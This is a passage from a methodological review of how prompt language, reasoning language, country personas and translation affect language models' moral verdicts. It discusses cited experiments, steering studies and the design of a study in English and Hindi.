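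Won and Hu acknowledge that without answers from people who speak these languages, we can't tell whether the persona answer or the native-language answer is closer to what a Korean would recommend. But their results show that a researcher can't replace a native-language prompt with a persona and expect the same advice.

### When a label calls up a stereotype

A persona may misrepresent a culture, so it is not a reliable measure of what the model has learned about that culture. If the persona and the language change the model's answers differently, the language effect could still come from culture.

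A model can learn about Egyptians from what they write for one another in Arabic and from what other people write about them in English. An Arabic prompt may draw more on the Arabic text, and an English prompt that names Egypt may draw more on the English text. The two cues would then have different effects even if both were entirely cultural. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite earlier work similarly suggesting that models stereotype cultures because they know them largely through English and from the outside. A model may also exaggerate cultural differences in trying to follow the prompt. If told to answer as a Russian, it may infer that being Russian should change its answer, even on questions where Russians and Americans largely agree.

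Durmus and colleagues found such a case in a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans call it unacceptable. The model chose "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would answer, and its explanation was that Russians hold conservative views on sexuality. Naming the nationality moved the model's share of "unacceptable" answers from about 30 percentage points below the Russian figure to about 43 points above it.

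Other personas were more stereotyped. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories with and without a country label. With the label, the non-English stories resembled one another more, and GPT-4o judged them more stereotyped.

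A persona can also be too general. With English prompts, Indian respondents' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the models' Indian persona, but at 0.57 with those of the persona used for Egypt. Perhaps the models have learned a rough pattern for traditional, religious societies and apply it more fully to some countries than to others. If so, naming a country would move answers in roughly the right direction for many countries without representing any of them well.

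Some stereotypes may be out of date. In Jeripity Venkata's survey benchmark, Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries, yet the advice for users who said in English that they were Japanese scored the same as the advice for Chinese and Mexican users. The paper attributes this to an old image of Japan in English-language media. But the benchmark is rough. It matches each dilemma with a single survey question, using the importance of religion to represent attitudes to seeing a therapist, and it puts some countries at the very end of the scale, which is implausible for a national average. Showing that the image is old would also require older surveys. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a suitable method, checking which of four survey waves a model's picture of a country most resembles when the prompt gives no year.

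The result is also ambiguous when a persona and a prompt language produce the same answer. If a prompt in Arabic suggests to the model that the user is an Arab, and the model responds with what English text says about Arabs, its answer will match the one it gives with an Arab persona. This would be an effect of culture in some sense, but not of Arabic speakers' own values.

Population benchmarks help, but a stereotyped answer can score well on them. Suppose Americans rate the acceptability of divorce at 6 on average and Egyptians at 3. A model might answer 6 in English, 1 when told to answer as an Egyptian, and 5 in Arabic. The persona answer and the Arabic answer are both two points from the Egyptian average, so their directional alignment is the same, even though the persona answer overshoots that average and the Arabic answer moves only a third of the way to it. If the Egyptian average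 were 2, the persona answer would be better aligned but would still exaggerate the difference between the two populations. So the better average match of personas in these studies doesn't show that they represent people accurately, and an Arabic answer that moves only a short way in the right direction may still reflect something the model learned from Arabic speakers.

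## Does the language of the question or the language of the reasoning matter more?

Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When asked a moral question in Chinese, they often reason in Chinese too, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the language of the question and the language of the reasoning. If the verdicts differ, the model may have interpreted the Chinese question differently, or reasoning in Chinese may have changed its judgment of the same case.

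Varying the question language and the reasoning language separately also helps to test whether translation errors explain the changes in judgment. If researchers change only the reasoning language, the model reads the same question each time, so a mistranslated question can't explain a different verdict.

### Crossing the two languages

Li, Kang and De Bie set the two languages separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. One model gave these verdicts:

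| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | The parents are in the wrong | The parents are not in the wrong |
| **Question in Chinese** | The parents are in the wrong | The parents are not in the wrong |

Here the verdict depends entirely on the reasoning language. An ordinary test would include only the top left and bottom right cells, so it would show that the verdict changes but not why.

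The full experiment used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, plus 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection into the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models completed all four conditions. Of the four others tested, two didn't reason in Chinese even when told to, and two don't produce separate reasoning.

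Let *Y(q, r)* be the share of harsh verdicts, meaning those that find the storyteller in the wrong, when the question is in language *q* and the reasoning in language *r*. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects for each model are:

*effect of prompt language = (|Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)|) ÷ 2*

*effect of reasoning language = (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|) ÷ 2*

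The vertical bars remove the sign, so a model that becomes five points harsher and one that becomes five points more lenient both count as five. Li and colleagues then averaged each effect over the nine models. The table below shows these averages along with the average flip rates.

| | Changing the prompt language | Changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the rate of harsh verdicts, Reddit dilemmas | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
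| Shift in the rate of harsh verdicts, Chinese dilemmas | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Flip rate, Reddit dilemmas | 18% | 18% |
| Flip rate, Chinese dilemmas | 16% | 13% |

Reasoning in Chinese made the models more lenient overall, while asking the question in Chinese shifted their judgments in no consistent direction across models. The shifts suggest that the reasoning language matters twice as much as the question language, but the flip rates suggest that it matters about as much or slightly less.

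### How flips cancel out

Both results can be right, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose a model gives harsh verdicts on 40 of 100 dilemmas when everything is in English:

| | Harsh to lenient | Lenient to harsh | Total flips | Harsh verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt language | 11 | 7 | 18 | 36 |
| Changing the reasoning language | 13 | 5 | 18 | 32 |

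Each change flips 18 verdicts, but the first lowers the number of harsh verdicts by four and the second by eight. Taking absolute values in the formulas doesn't prevent this mismatch, because it happens after each model's verdicts are averaged. It only stops a model that becomes harsher from cancelling out one that becomes more lenient.

Which language matters more therefore depends on what one wants to know. Changing the language of the question is about as likely to change the verdict on a single dilemma as changing the language of the reasoning. But the reasoning language matters more for whether a model is stricter in one language than in another.

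Some of the flips in both directions are probably noise. Li and colleagues ran each dilemma once per condition, in a single wording, so we don't know how often verdicts would flip by chance. When Jin and colleagues reworded their self-driving-car dilemmas, the answers often changed even when the language stayed the same. The same dilemmas also tended to flip under both changes, as we would expect if they were close calls. Li and colleagues estimate that either change alone would flip roughly half of the unstable verdicts, but they inferred this from overall rates and didn't count the dilemmas.

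### Three models account for the difference

To check whether the translations had affected the results, Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Chinese versions from Google Translate. Eight models completed it, and the average shifts were again 3.4 points for the prompt language and 7.8 for the reasoning language. So the original translations can't be the main reason for the difference between the two effects.

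The reasoning language mattered much more than the prompt language in three models and no more in the other five, so "twice as much" doesn't describe a typical model. Changing the reasoning language shifted Baidu's Ernie by 27.9 points, DeepSeek by 10.4 and Nvidia's Nemotron by 7.7. For the other five, including Claude and Grok, the average shift was 3.3 points whether the reasoning language or the prompt language changed.

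The original figures are also inconsistent. The rates listed for each model give average shifts of 7.2 and 11.3 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 2.0 and 6.2 on the Chinese ones, which don't match the paper's published averages. Grok's listed rate of harsh verdicts rises by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but its reported share of flipped verdicts is only 12%. If both figures cover the same dilemmas, the rate can't have risen by more than 12 points. The reasoning language has the larger average effect in every version of the figures, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

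### Severity and priorities

A model could become more lenient in Chinese because it cares about different things, or because it cares about the same things but is slower to condemn. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how strongly each moral foundation features in the storyteller's perspective, from −2 to 2. They split authority into family and institutional authority, for a total of seven ratings per dilemma. They then fitted this equation for each model and condition, where *P* is the probability of a harsh verdict:

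*log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = severity + sum of (weight × rating) over the seven ratings*

The weights represent the model's priorities, and severity is its tendency toward a harsh verdict when every rating is zero. On the English-language Reddit dilemmas, Ernie's severity fell from 0.22 to −0.73 when its reasoning switched to Chinese. With all ratings at zero, that lowers the chance of a harsh verdict from 55% to 33%.

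The order of the priorities changed much less. Rankings from different language conditions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. This resembles Farid and colleagues' finding that models gave fairly similar kinds of reasons in different languages even when their verdicts differed.

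A stable ranking is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of cultural conditioning. If reasoning in Chinese brought out a distinct morality of family duty, then loyalty and family authority should have moved up the ranking. A general change in severity could come from a habit of favouring one letter. The models had to answer "Y" for in the wrong or "N" for not in the wrong, so a stronger tendency to answer "N" after reasoning in Chinese would look like leniency. Swapping the meanings of the two letters would test this.

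However, a ranking of seven weights is a coarse measure. Care had by far the largest weight in almost every condition, which helps keep the order stable even when the smaller weights change. The prompt language also changed the weight of purity about twice as much as the reasoning language did. That might be a real change in priorities, but the models doing the rating agreed less about purity than about any other foundation.

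Some individual replies do sound cultural. In one dilemma, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. In English, a model found her in the wrong for imposing a needless rule on guests under severe stress. In Chinese, it sided with her, reasoning that hosts may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Li and colleagues present this as the reasoning language bringing out a different moral framework, but the language of the question changed too, so the comparison can't show which one was responsible. They also chose this example because the verdict flipped and the priorities behind it shifted a great deal.

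### Is "think as a native speaker" a persona?

To set the reasoning language, Li and colleagues told the models, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or gave the equivalent instruction for English. This instruction also assigns the model an identity, so a model might become more lenient because it is imitating a Chinese person, which it could do in any language.

Ernie's results suggest this is a serious problem. When given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet its listed rate of harsh verdicts was 43.6% with that instruction and 31.5% with the instruction to think in Chinese. If Ernie reasoned in Chinese both times, the reasoning language can't explain the 12-point difference, but the persona might. The inconsistencies in the listed rates call for caution here too.

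Other models also did not always follow the instruction, and DeepSeek and Grok followed it in about three quarters of these cases. Among the six models that followed it at least 94% of the time, changing the reasoning language moved the rate of harsh verdicts by 5.2 points, and changing the prompt language moved it by 3.5. Among the other three, the figures were 10.7 and 3.1. The reasoning language still has the larger effect in the six models, but it is about one and a half times as large as the effect of the prompt language, not twice.

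Li and colleagues also tried to remove the persona's influence by telling three models to answer 30 dilemmas in Chinese while keeping the moral standards they would use in English. Ernie's answers flipped relative to English on 11 dilemmas, compared with 15 under the native-speaker instruction, a 27% drop. Qwen and Claude each had one fewer flip, which amounts to drops of 12% and 33%. The test is far too small to show how much of the effect a persona explains, and Li and colleagues call it exploratory.

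They also point out that verdicts flip when the prompt language changes but the native-speaker instruction stays the same. This shows that the prompt language has its own effect, but not that the effect they attribute to the reasoning language comes from reasoning rather than from the persona.

Researchers can set the reasoning language without assigning the model a persona. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) inserted a short phrase at the start of the model's reasoning, saying in the user's language that it would think in that language. This raised the share of replies reasoned in that language from roughly 45–50% to well above 90%. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the inserted phrase was only a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and both the question and the final answer stayed in English. Repeating the moral-dilemma experiment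 with such a phrase in place of the native-speaker persona would show whether the shift depends on the persona.

Even without a persona, the effect might not be cultural. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, models answered more accurately when they reasoned in English, even if the question was in another language. *MET* (2026) similarly found that making a small Qwen model reason in the user's language through prompting alone lowered its performance on moral tasks by an average of 2.17 points. Changing the reasoning language can therefore introduce mistakes as well as different norms.

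*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) tested a Japanese reasoning model on commonsense morality items, some written in Japanese and others translated from English. The model scored below a comparison model on both sets, although one would expect reasoning in Japanese to help most on items written by Japanese speakers. Its reasoning training had covered mathematics, coding and logic, and may have made it worse at social judgment generally, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning in Japanese.

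### Does the written reasoning determine the verdict?

The models' Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, but much of this difference may come from the writing system. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing. "Paternity test", for example, takes 14 characters in English, counting the space, and four in Chinese (亲子鉴定). The models may also have reasoned less in Chinese, which could explain why they were more lenient in it, since Li and colleagues found that lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Counting the considerations in the reasoning in each language would test this better than counting characters.

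Li and colleagues also compared 13,017 pairs of replies to the Reddit dilemmas, with only the reasoning language changed within each pair. The verdict flipped in 19.3% of pairs, about two thirds of the time from harsh to lenient. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5% still flipped. So either small differences in the reasoning can decide a verdict, or something other than the reasoning's content affects it, such as the persona or the language of the reply.

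The flip rate fell to 2.9% in pairs where the final explanations were also very similar. This is less informative than it looks, because each explanation justifies its verdict, so explanations for opposite verdicts are unlikely to be alike.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a more direct test, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If a model already gives its lenient verdict after a sentence or two of reasoning in Chinese, most of the reasoning it would have written next can't be the cause of that verdict.

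All of Li and colleagues' results concern English and Chinese, so the results can't show whether Chinese in particular makes models more lenient or whether any language other than English would do the same. Repeating the experiment in Spanish and Hindi would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Do models work in English internally?

The text a model writes does not always accurately show how it reaches an answer. Researchers with access to the model's internal state can look there for more direct evidence. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers.

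*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) converted models' internal states into the words they most resembled. Before Llama 3.1 70B produced the French words in a sentence about a boat, its states resembled the English words "water", "lake" and "sun". In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English in this way ranged from 41% in Aya, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2. This happened mostly with nouns and verbs.

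Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to a model's internal state to push its output in some direction. Vectors for a topic such as animals worked best when made from English sentences, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers conclude that the models make key decisions in a form closest to English.

If moral reasoning works the same way, a model writing in Chinese may be reasoning partly in English-like terms, which would help explain why the reasoning language made little difference in several models. But an internal state that resembles the English word "duty" need not reflect English speakers' views about duty. The experiments covered ordinary words and capital cities, so they don't show how a model weighs a promise against a parent's wishes.

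In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite. They asked a small version of Gemma 2 factual questions about seven countries in each country's language, and measured how much the model's internal pathways overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The pathways depended much more on the language than on the country. For questions about the United States, the English and Chinese pathways overlapped by only 0.02. Within English, the pathways for questions about the United States and those for questions about China overlapped by 0.19.

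The two findings are compatible. A model reads and produces different words in each language, so much of the pathway will differ even if the steps in between are similar. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model stores a separate set of norms for each language.

### Can language and culture be separated inside a model?

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons, the smallest units of a model, that were active mainly for one language or one culture. They used Wikipedia to find the language neurons, and proverbs, survey statements, stories and other cultural material to find the culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not language neurons. Switching off these neurons for one culture made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on how well they predicted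 text from others.

Culture seems partly separable from language here, but the result may also partly reflect style. Proverbs and slang differ from Wikipedia in style as well as in culture, so some "culture neurons" may respond to informal German, for example, rather than to German norms. Namazifard and Galke measured how well the models predicted text, not how the models judged anything.

Veselovsky and colleagues steered models' answers using vectors made by comparing a model's internal states on English prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Russia". Adding the Russia vector raised the share of Russian answers from 55% to 78%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country. Vectors made in English also worked on prompts in other languages. Vectors made by comparing a question with its translation worked less well, which fits the earlier finding that language is a weaker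 cue than a country label.

In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) described it as an open question whether vectors for moral judgments also carry over between languages. That September, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Same Values, Different Languages?* that such vectors do carry over for at least some values. They wrote dilemmas in Chinese around 12 values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, which match the "core socialist values" promoted by the Chinese government. Vectors made from these dilemmas increased support for the values in Chinese and in all five other languages tested. The models must therefore represent these values in partly the same way across languages.

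The values may not be distinctively Chinese. In each dilemma, the alternative to the favoured action puts short-term or personal gain first, so the vectors may just make a model favour decent behaviour. Before steering, three of the four models supported the supposedly Chinese values less in Chinese than in English, and the fourth supported them equally. The gap was largest for Mistral, which scored 64 out of 100 in Chinese and 88 in English. Cultural conditioning predicts the opposite pattern, although Mistral's low score may reflect a poor command of Chinese.

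*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared vectors for values that models express on their own with vectors for values that a prompt tells them to hold. Both kinds changed questionnaire answers in every language tested, but the prompted vectors generally had a stronger effect. The two kinds also relied on partly different neurons. So a model told to think as a native Chinese speaker may reach its verdict differently from one that simply reasons in Chinese.

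Steering can also change more than researchers intend. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three models along one of the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, but the models also moved along the other. The two dimensions are correlated in people too, so the models may have learned a real pattern. Even so, researchers can't assume that a steering vector for one value will leave others unchanged.

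These experiments show that altering a model's internal state can change its answers, but not that switching from English to Chinese alters that state in the same way. To test that, researchers could copy the model's internal state from a run with Chinese reasoning into one with English reasoning and see whether the verdict on the paternity test changes. Veselovsky and colleagues did something similar for names and customs. If the verdict did change, the experiment would show where in the model that happens, but the leniency could still come from Chinese writers, post-training or a habit of answering "N".

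## Designing a study that can tell the explanations apart

Some researchers have crossed the prompt language with a country label and others with the reasoning language, but each team used its own items and models. We can't separate the effects by comparing a result about family quarrels with one about workplace values. To tell the explanations apart, a single study would have to apply all the manipulations to the same items. Suppose such a study asks a model in English and Hindi whether various acts are acceptable, and the model answers yes less often in Hindi.

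### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "the gap" is the difference between approval in English and in Hindi. Round-trip items are the Hindi items translated back into English, so the model reads English text that contains the changes introduced during translation.

| Manipulation | Cultural conditioning | Translation | Competence | Answering behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second translator for the Hindi items | Gap stays | Gap changes | Gap stays | Gap stays, unless the answer words change |
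| Round-trip items asked in English | Same answers as the English originals | Answers move towards the Hindi ones | Same answers as the English originals | Same answers as the English originals |
| Control items with agreed answers | Few errors in either language | Errors on mistranslated items | More errors in Hindi on most topics | More missing answers in Hindi, or a lean towards one answer |
| Indian country label on English items | Answers move towards the Hindi ones | No change | No change | Refusals may change |
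| Reasoning in Hindi about English items | Answers move towards the Hindi ones | No change | Answers drift, with more errors on control items | Answers move if the habit depends on the language the model writes in |
| Native-origin Hindi items, also translated into English | Closer to Hindi speakers' verdicts when asked in Hindi | Gap shrinks or reverses | Further from Hindi speakers' verdicts when asked in Hindi | Same lean as on the other items |

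No single row of the table is enough to tell the four explanations apart. Using a second translator tests the translation explanation but provides little evidence about the other three. Reasoning in Hindi should change the model's answers if either cultural conditioning or competence is the cause, and only the control items can show which. A country label can prompt a stereotype, so a change in answers there is weaker evidence for cultural conditioning than it looks.

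Real results will also fall between the cells. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li and colleagues replaced their original Chinese translations with Google's, and the average difference between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. The 95% interval for the change ran from about 0 to 7.4 points, so the drop is not strong evidence for the translation explanation. The choice of translator may have made almost no difference or accounted for most of the gap. A study needs enough items and translators to narrow that range.

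### Controls that share the translation

A parallel control is a non-moral item that closely matches a moral one. A moral item might describe Ravi, who borrowed 500 rupees from Meena, returned 300 and pretends to have forgotten the rest, and ask whether this is acceptable. Its control could use the same people and sums and ask whether Ravi still owes Meena money. The same translator translates both items into Hindi, and the model answers both with the same Hindi words for yes and no. If the translator tends to drop negations, or the model tends to answer with the Hindi word for no, the control answers should also be less accurate.

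If yes is the right answer to half of the controls, accuracy shows how much the model understands, and the share of yes answers shows whether it leans towards one word. Guessing evenly between yes and no would lower accuracy but leave that share at about half.

Well-matched moral and non-moral items are hard to write. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral judgments with four other kinds of norm: prudence, etiquette, taste and standards of evidence. Each item was a pair of sentences differing in the feature under test. The sentences differed by an average of 7.7 tokens in the added non-moral pairs and 4.2 in the moral pairs. Both sentences had the same number of tokens in only 15% of the added non-moral pairs, compared with 64% of the moral pairs. A model might treat the two sets differently because of these token differences alone.

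Etiquette and taste are also poor controls for a comparison of languages because they vary between cultures. Questions about prudence and evidence are safer, but they still need testing on people. Harzing's supposedly neutral questions about elective courses also showed a language effect.

The prompts must also have the same format in every condition. Lin and colleagues at first printed the option letters twice in one condition and once in the other. English-centred and Chinese-optimised models seemed to react differently to more natural Chinese, but the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected the prompts.

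A study also needs items on which the answer *should* change, to show that it could detect a real difference. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) did this by switching a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B. A study of languages could deliberately alter a few Hindi items so that their answers should change too.

### A worked example

Suppose the model approves of 60% of the acts in English and 48% in Hindi, a gap of 12 points. It approves of 56% when it reads the round-trip items, which were translated into Hindi and back into English. Only the wording differs between the two English versions, so the wording explains 4 of the 12 points.

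The model answers 95% of the control items correctly in English and 88% in Hindi. If it understands a share *c* of them and guesses evenly on the rest, half of its guesses will be right:

*accuracy = c + (1 − c) ÷ 2, so c = 2 × accuracy − 1*

This gives 0.90 for English and 0.76 for Hindi. Let *p* be the approval rate on the moral items that the model understands. In English:

*0.60 = 0.90 × p + 0.10 × 0.5, so p = 0.611*

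If the model applied the same standards in Hindi and merely guessed more often, its approval rate would be:

*0.76 × 0.611 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.584*

Guessing therefore explains about 1.6 points, and 12 − 4 − 1.6 leaves 6.4.

Suppose also that rewording the items within one language rarely changes approval by more than 3 points. This noise floor is a threshold for judging the remaining gap, not an amount to subtract from it. The gap of 6.4 points is about twice the floor, so it is probably real. The 4 points for changed wording are less certain, because almost any rewording might have moved approval by nearly that much.

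Cultural conditioning could explain the remaining 6.4 points, but so could an answering habit that affects only moral questions, or a translation error that the round trip concealed. The country label and the native-origin items would help to tell these explanations apart. If the model left some prompts unanswered, the researcher would first need to calculate the worst-case bounds.

### What happens when an assumption fails

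The calculation's most important assumption is that guesses are evenly split. The table shows the results if the model instead always guessed the same way in both languages, with overall control accuracy still at 95% and 88%.

| How the model guesses | Hindi accuracy when yes is right | Hindi accuracy when no is right | Points explained by guessing | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 88% | 88% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
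| Always no | 76% | 100% | 9.3 | −1.3 |
| Always yes | 100% | 76% | −6.2 | 14.2 |

A model that answers "no" whenever it fails to understand a question would produce the whole gap without any difference in values. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for control items whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", because overall accuracy can't reveal this pattern.

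The controls may also be easier than the moral items. A model that follows a question about who owes money could still lose track of a long quarrel between relatives. The result is fairly robust if the model guesses evenly between the answers when it doesn't understand an item. The remaining gap would then fall to the noise floor only if the model understood as few as 45% of the moral items in Hindi, rather than the 76% estimated from the controls. The calculation is less useful if the model misreads items consistently, for example by mistaking the borrower for the lender, because it assumes that the model guesses.

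The return translation may be unfaithful. Lin and colleagues note that it can introduce its own errors, produce unnatural English, and handle some subjects worse than others. These problems would usually make the effect of wording look too large. The effect can also look too small if the return translator corrects a mistake, as when "Faux" becomes "Wrong" again. If the changed wording accounts for 8 points and the return translation hides half of them, only 2.4 points remain, which is below the floor. Using several return translators helps, and a bilingual reader should compare each Hindi item directly with its English original.

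Finally, the calculation adds the effects together as if they were independent, which isn't quite true even in this example. If we start from the 56% approval on the round-trip items instead of the original 60%, guessing explains only 0.9 points, and 7.1 remain. The problem is worse if every effect can change the judgments on the same items, as seems to be the case for many of the Reddit dilemmas. But in a regression on those dilemmas, Li and colleagues found no significant interaction between the prompt language and the reasoning language, so effects on an average may roughly add up even when they flip the same individual judgments. A researcher can test whether the translation effect is independent by correcting some of the Hindi items and checking whether the correction matters more for models that do badly on the controls.

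### How much rewording alone changes

Survey researchers have known since at least the 1970s that people answer differently when a question's wording changes slightly. One remedy is to give different wordings to random halves of a sample. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) addresses the same problem in surveys of simulated people and proposes a significance test meant to give stable results across wordings.

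Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) made an early comparison for language models in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*. They had six open models, all now long out of date, answer a 24-question survey of cultural values as 54 people of different nationalities, ages and sexes. They then either shuffled the answer options in English or asked the questions in Chinese. On their scale, a score above 1 means two sets of answers differ more than those of people from different countries typically do.

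Changing the language produced an average score of 0.81. Shuffling the options, which should have had no effect, produced 0.57, about 70% as much. The paper calls language the most significant factor, which is true on average, but shuffling had the larger effect for two of the six models. The paper also reports large differences between bigger and smaller versions of the same model and attributes them to ability. A language comparison based on a single model may therefore reflect that model's ability more than the languages.

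*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives better figures for moral verdicts than tests that shuffle answer options, because it measures the effect of rewording. The study had four models from 2024 and 2025 assign blame in 2,939 English dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Li and colleagues also used. Repeating the same prompt gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's own language, flipped 24.3%.

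Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt language flipped 18% of verdicts on such dilemmas, well above the noise floor for small edits and below the figure for retelling. The comparison is rough, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five verdicts and Li and colleagues only two, but it shows that the noise floor depends on the kind of rewording. The Chinese translations involved more than small edits. In one post, YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a WeChat link. In another, a "frenemy" became a "plastic sister". A fair noise floor would come from English rewordings that make similar changes.

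Newer models seem steadier, at least in English. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* found that paraphrasing flipped under 9% of the decisions made by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that flipped when the same prompt was repeated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. With only ten pairs, the true rates could be about 20 percentage points away from those observed. Neither result shows how steady these models are in Hindi, so a study must measure how often rewording or repetition alone changes verdicts in each language it tests.

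Averages can also be unstable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reworded its political questionnaire by translating each language version into German and back. In English, the rewording shifted four of the five models' scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic scale, whereas switching from English to Spanish had shifted the models' scores by an average of 0.8. Some of the change may have come from running the original and reworded questionnaires in separate sessions. Even so, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift in Spanish was about twice as large as the variation between repeated runs, and it disappeared when both language versions were reworded.

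Averaging over more items reduces the noise from rewording. If rewording typically moves approval of a single item by 20 points in a random direction, it will typically move the average of 100 items by 2 points and of 400 items by 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that only random variation shrinks this way. A badly translated answer scale affects every item alike, so adding items won't reduce the error it causes.

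### One statistical model for all the prompts

A mixed-effects model can estimate all these influences together. It combines fixed effects, which are the contrasts the researcher wants to measure, with random effects, which allow for variation among the particular items, translators and language models in the study. For the English–Hindi study, with *P* as the probability of a yes, it could be:

*log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + w × W + h × H + m × M + d × (H × M) + item + translator + model*

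*W* is 1 if the item has been through translation, *H* is 1 if the prompt is in Hindi, and *M* is 1 if the item is moral. Each is otherwise 0. Round-trip items have *W* = 1 and *H* = 0, so the effect of changed wording (*w*) can be estimated separately from the effect of prompt language (*h*). The main quantity is *d*, the extra shift that Hindi causes on moral items compared with the controls. It can still include the effects of guessing, so the researcher also needs the controls' accuracy.

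If the items didn't vary, the fall from 60% to 56% in the worked example would be −0.16 on this scale, and the fall from 56% to 48% would be −0.32. On the same scale, an 8-point fall from 98% to 90% on an easy control is about five times as large as an 8-point fall from 60% to 52%. Researchers should therefore convert the results back to percentages before comparing moral items with controls.

The analysis should give each item, translator and language model its own starting level. It should also let the effect of Hindi differ between items and between models, and the effect of translation differ between translators. The regression by Li and colleagues gave each language model its own starting level but had no term for the dilemma, so it treated many verdicts on the same story as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. In a separate analysis, they found that the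 variance between models in sensitivity to the reasoning language was six times the variance in sensitivity to the prompt language.

How the Hindi gap varies across translators, models and items can help identify its cause. If the gap depends mostly on who translated the items, translation is the likely cause. If it varies widely between models given the same text, competence or post-training is more likely. If particular items shift with every translator and every model, they may concern subjects on which the cultures differ, or contain a word with no close Hindi equivalent. *DEPART* (2026) similarly divides the differences between languages in multilingual test scores into a general part, a part specific to each model and a part specific to each test.

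A study needs more than one translation per item to tell the explanations apart, because results can depend heavily on who prepares the text. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two AI models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in the voices of 36 personas, and an AI system scored the rewrites. Among versions of the same complaint, 47% of the variation in scores came from which model did the rewriting. Each model wrote only one version per persona, so the study couldn't fully separate a persona's effect from the chance wording of a single paraphrase. A translation study has the same problem unless each translator produces at least two versions of some items.

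Language itself is better treated as a fixed effect, because the share of variation "due to language" depends heavily on which languages are in the sample. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) found that language accounted for 26% of the variation in sentiment scores for chatbots' descriptions of companies across eight languages, but only 5% without English. The English descriptions may have been more negative, or the automatic scorer may have treated English differently because it was the only one of the eight languages in the scorer's sentiment training. A separate estimate for each language would have made English's influence on the result easier to see.

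A study of reasonable size might use 200 moral items and 200 controls, each in five English wordings, five Hindi translations and five round-trip versions. Asking each version five times would take 30,000 prompts per model, or 180,000 for six models. That is far fewer than Huang used to study answering habits in English.

### Can language and culture be separated at all?

One could object that the design is wrong to treat language and culture as separable, because a language's moral vocabulary is part of its culture. For example, Chinese has a word, *xiào*, for what children owe their parents. Few English speakers would use the usual translation, "filial piety", about their own family. A translator who uses *xiào* in the Chinese version of a dilemma adds a moral claim that the English lacked, but one who avoids it leaves out what a Chinese speaker would naturally say. There may therefore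 be no way to ask the same question in both languages.

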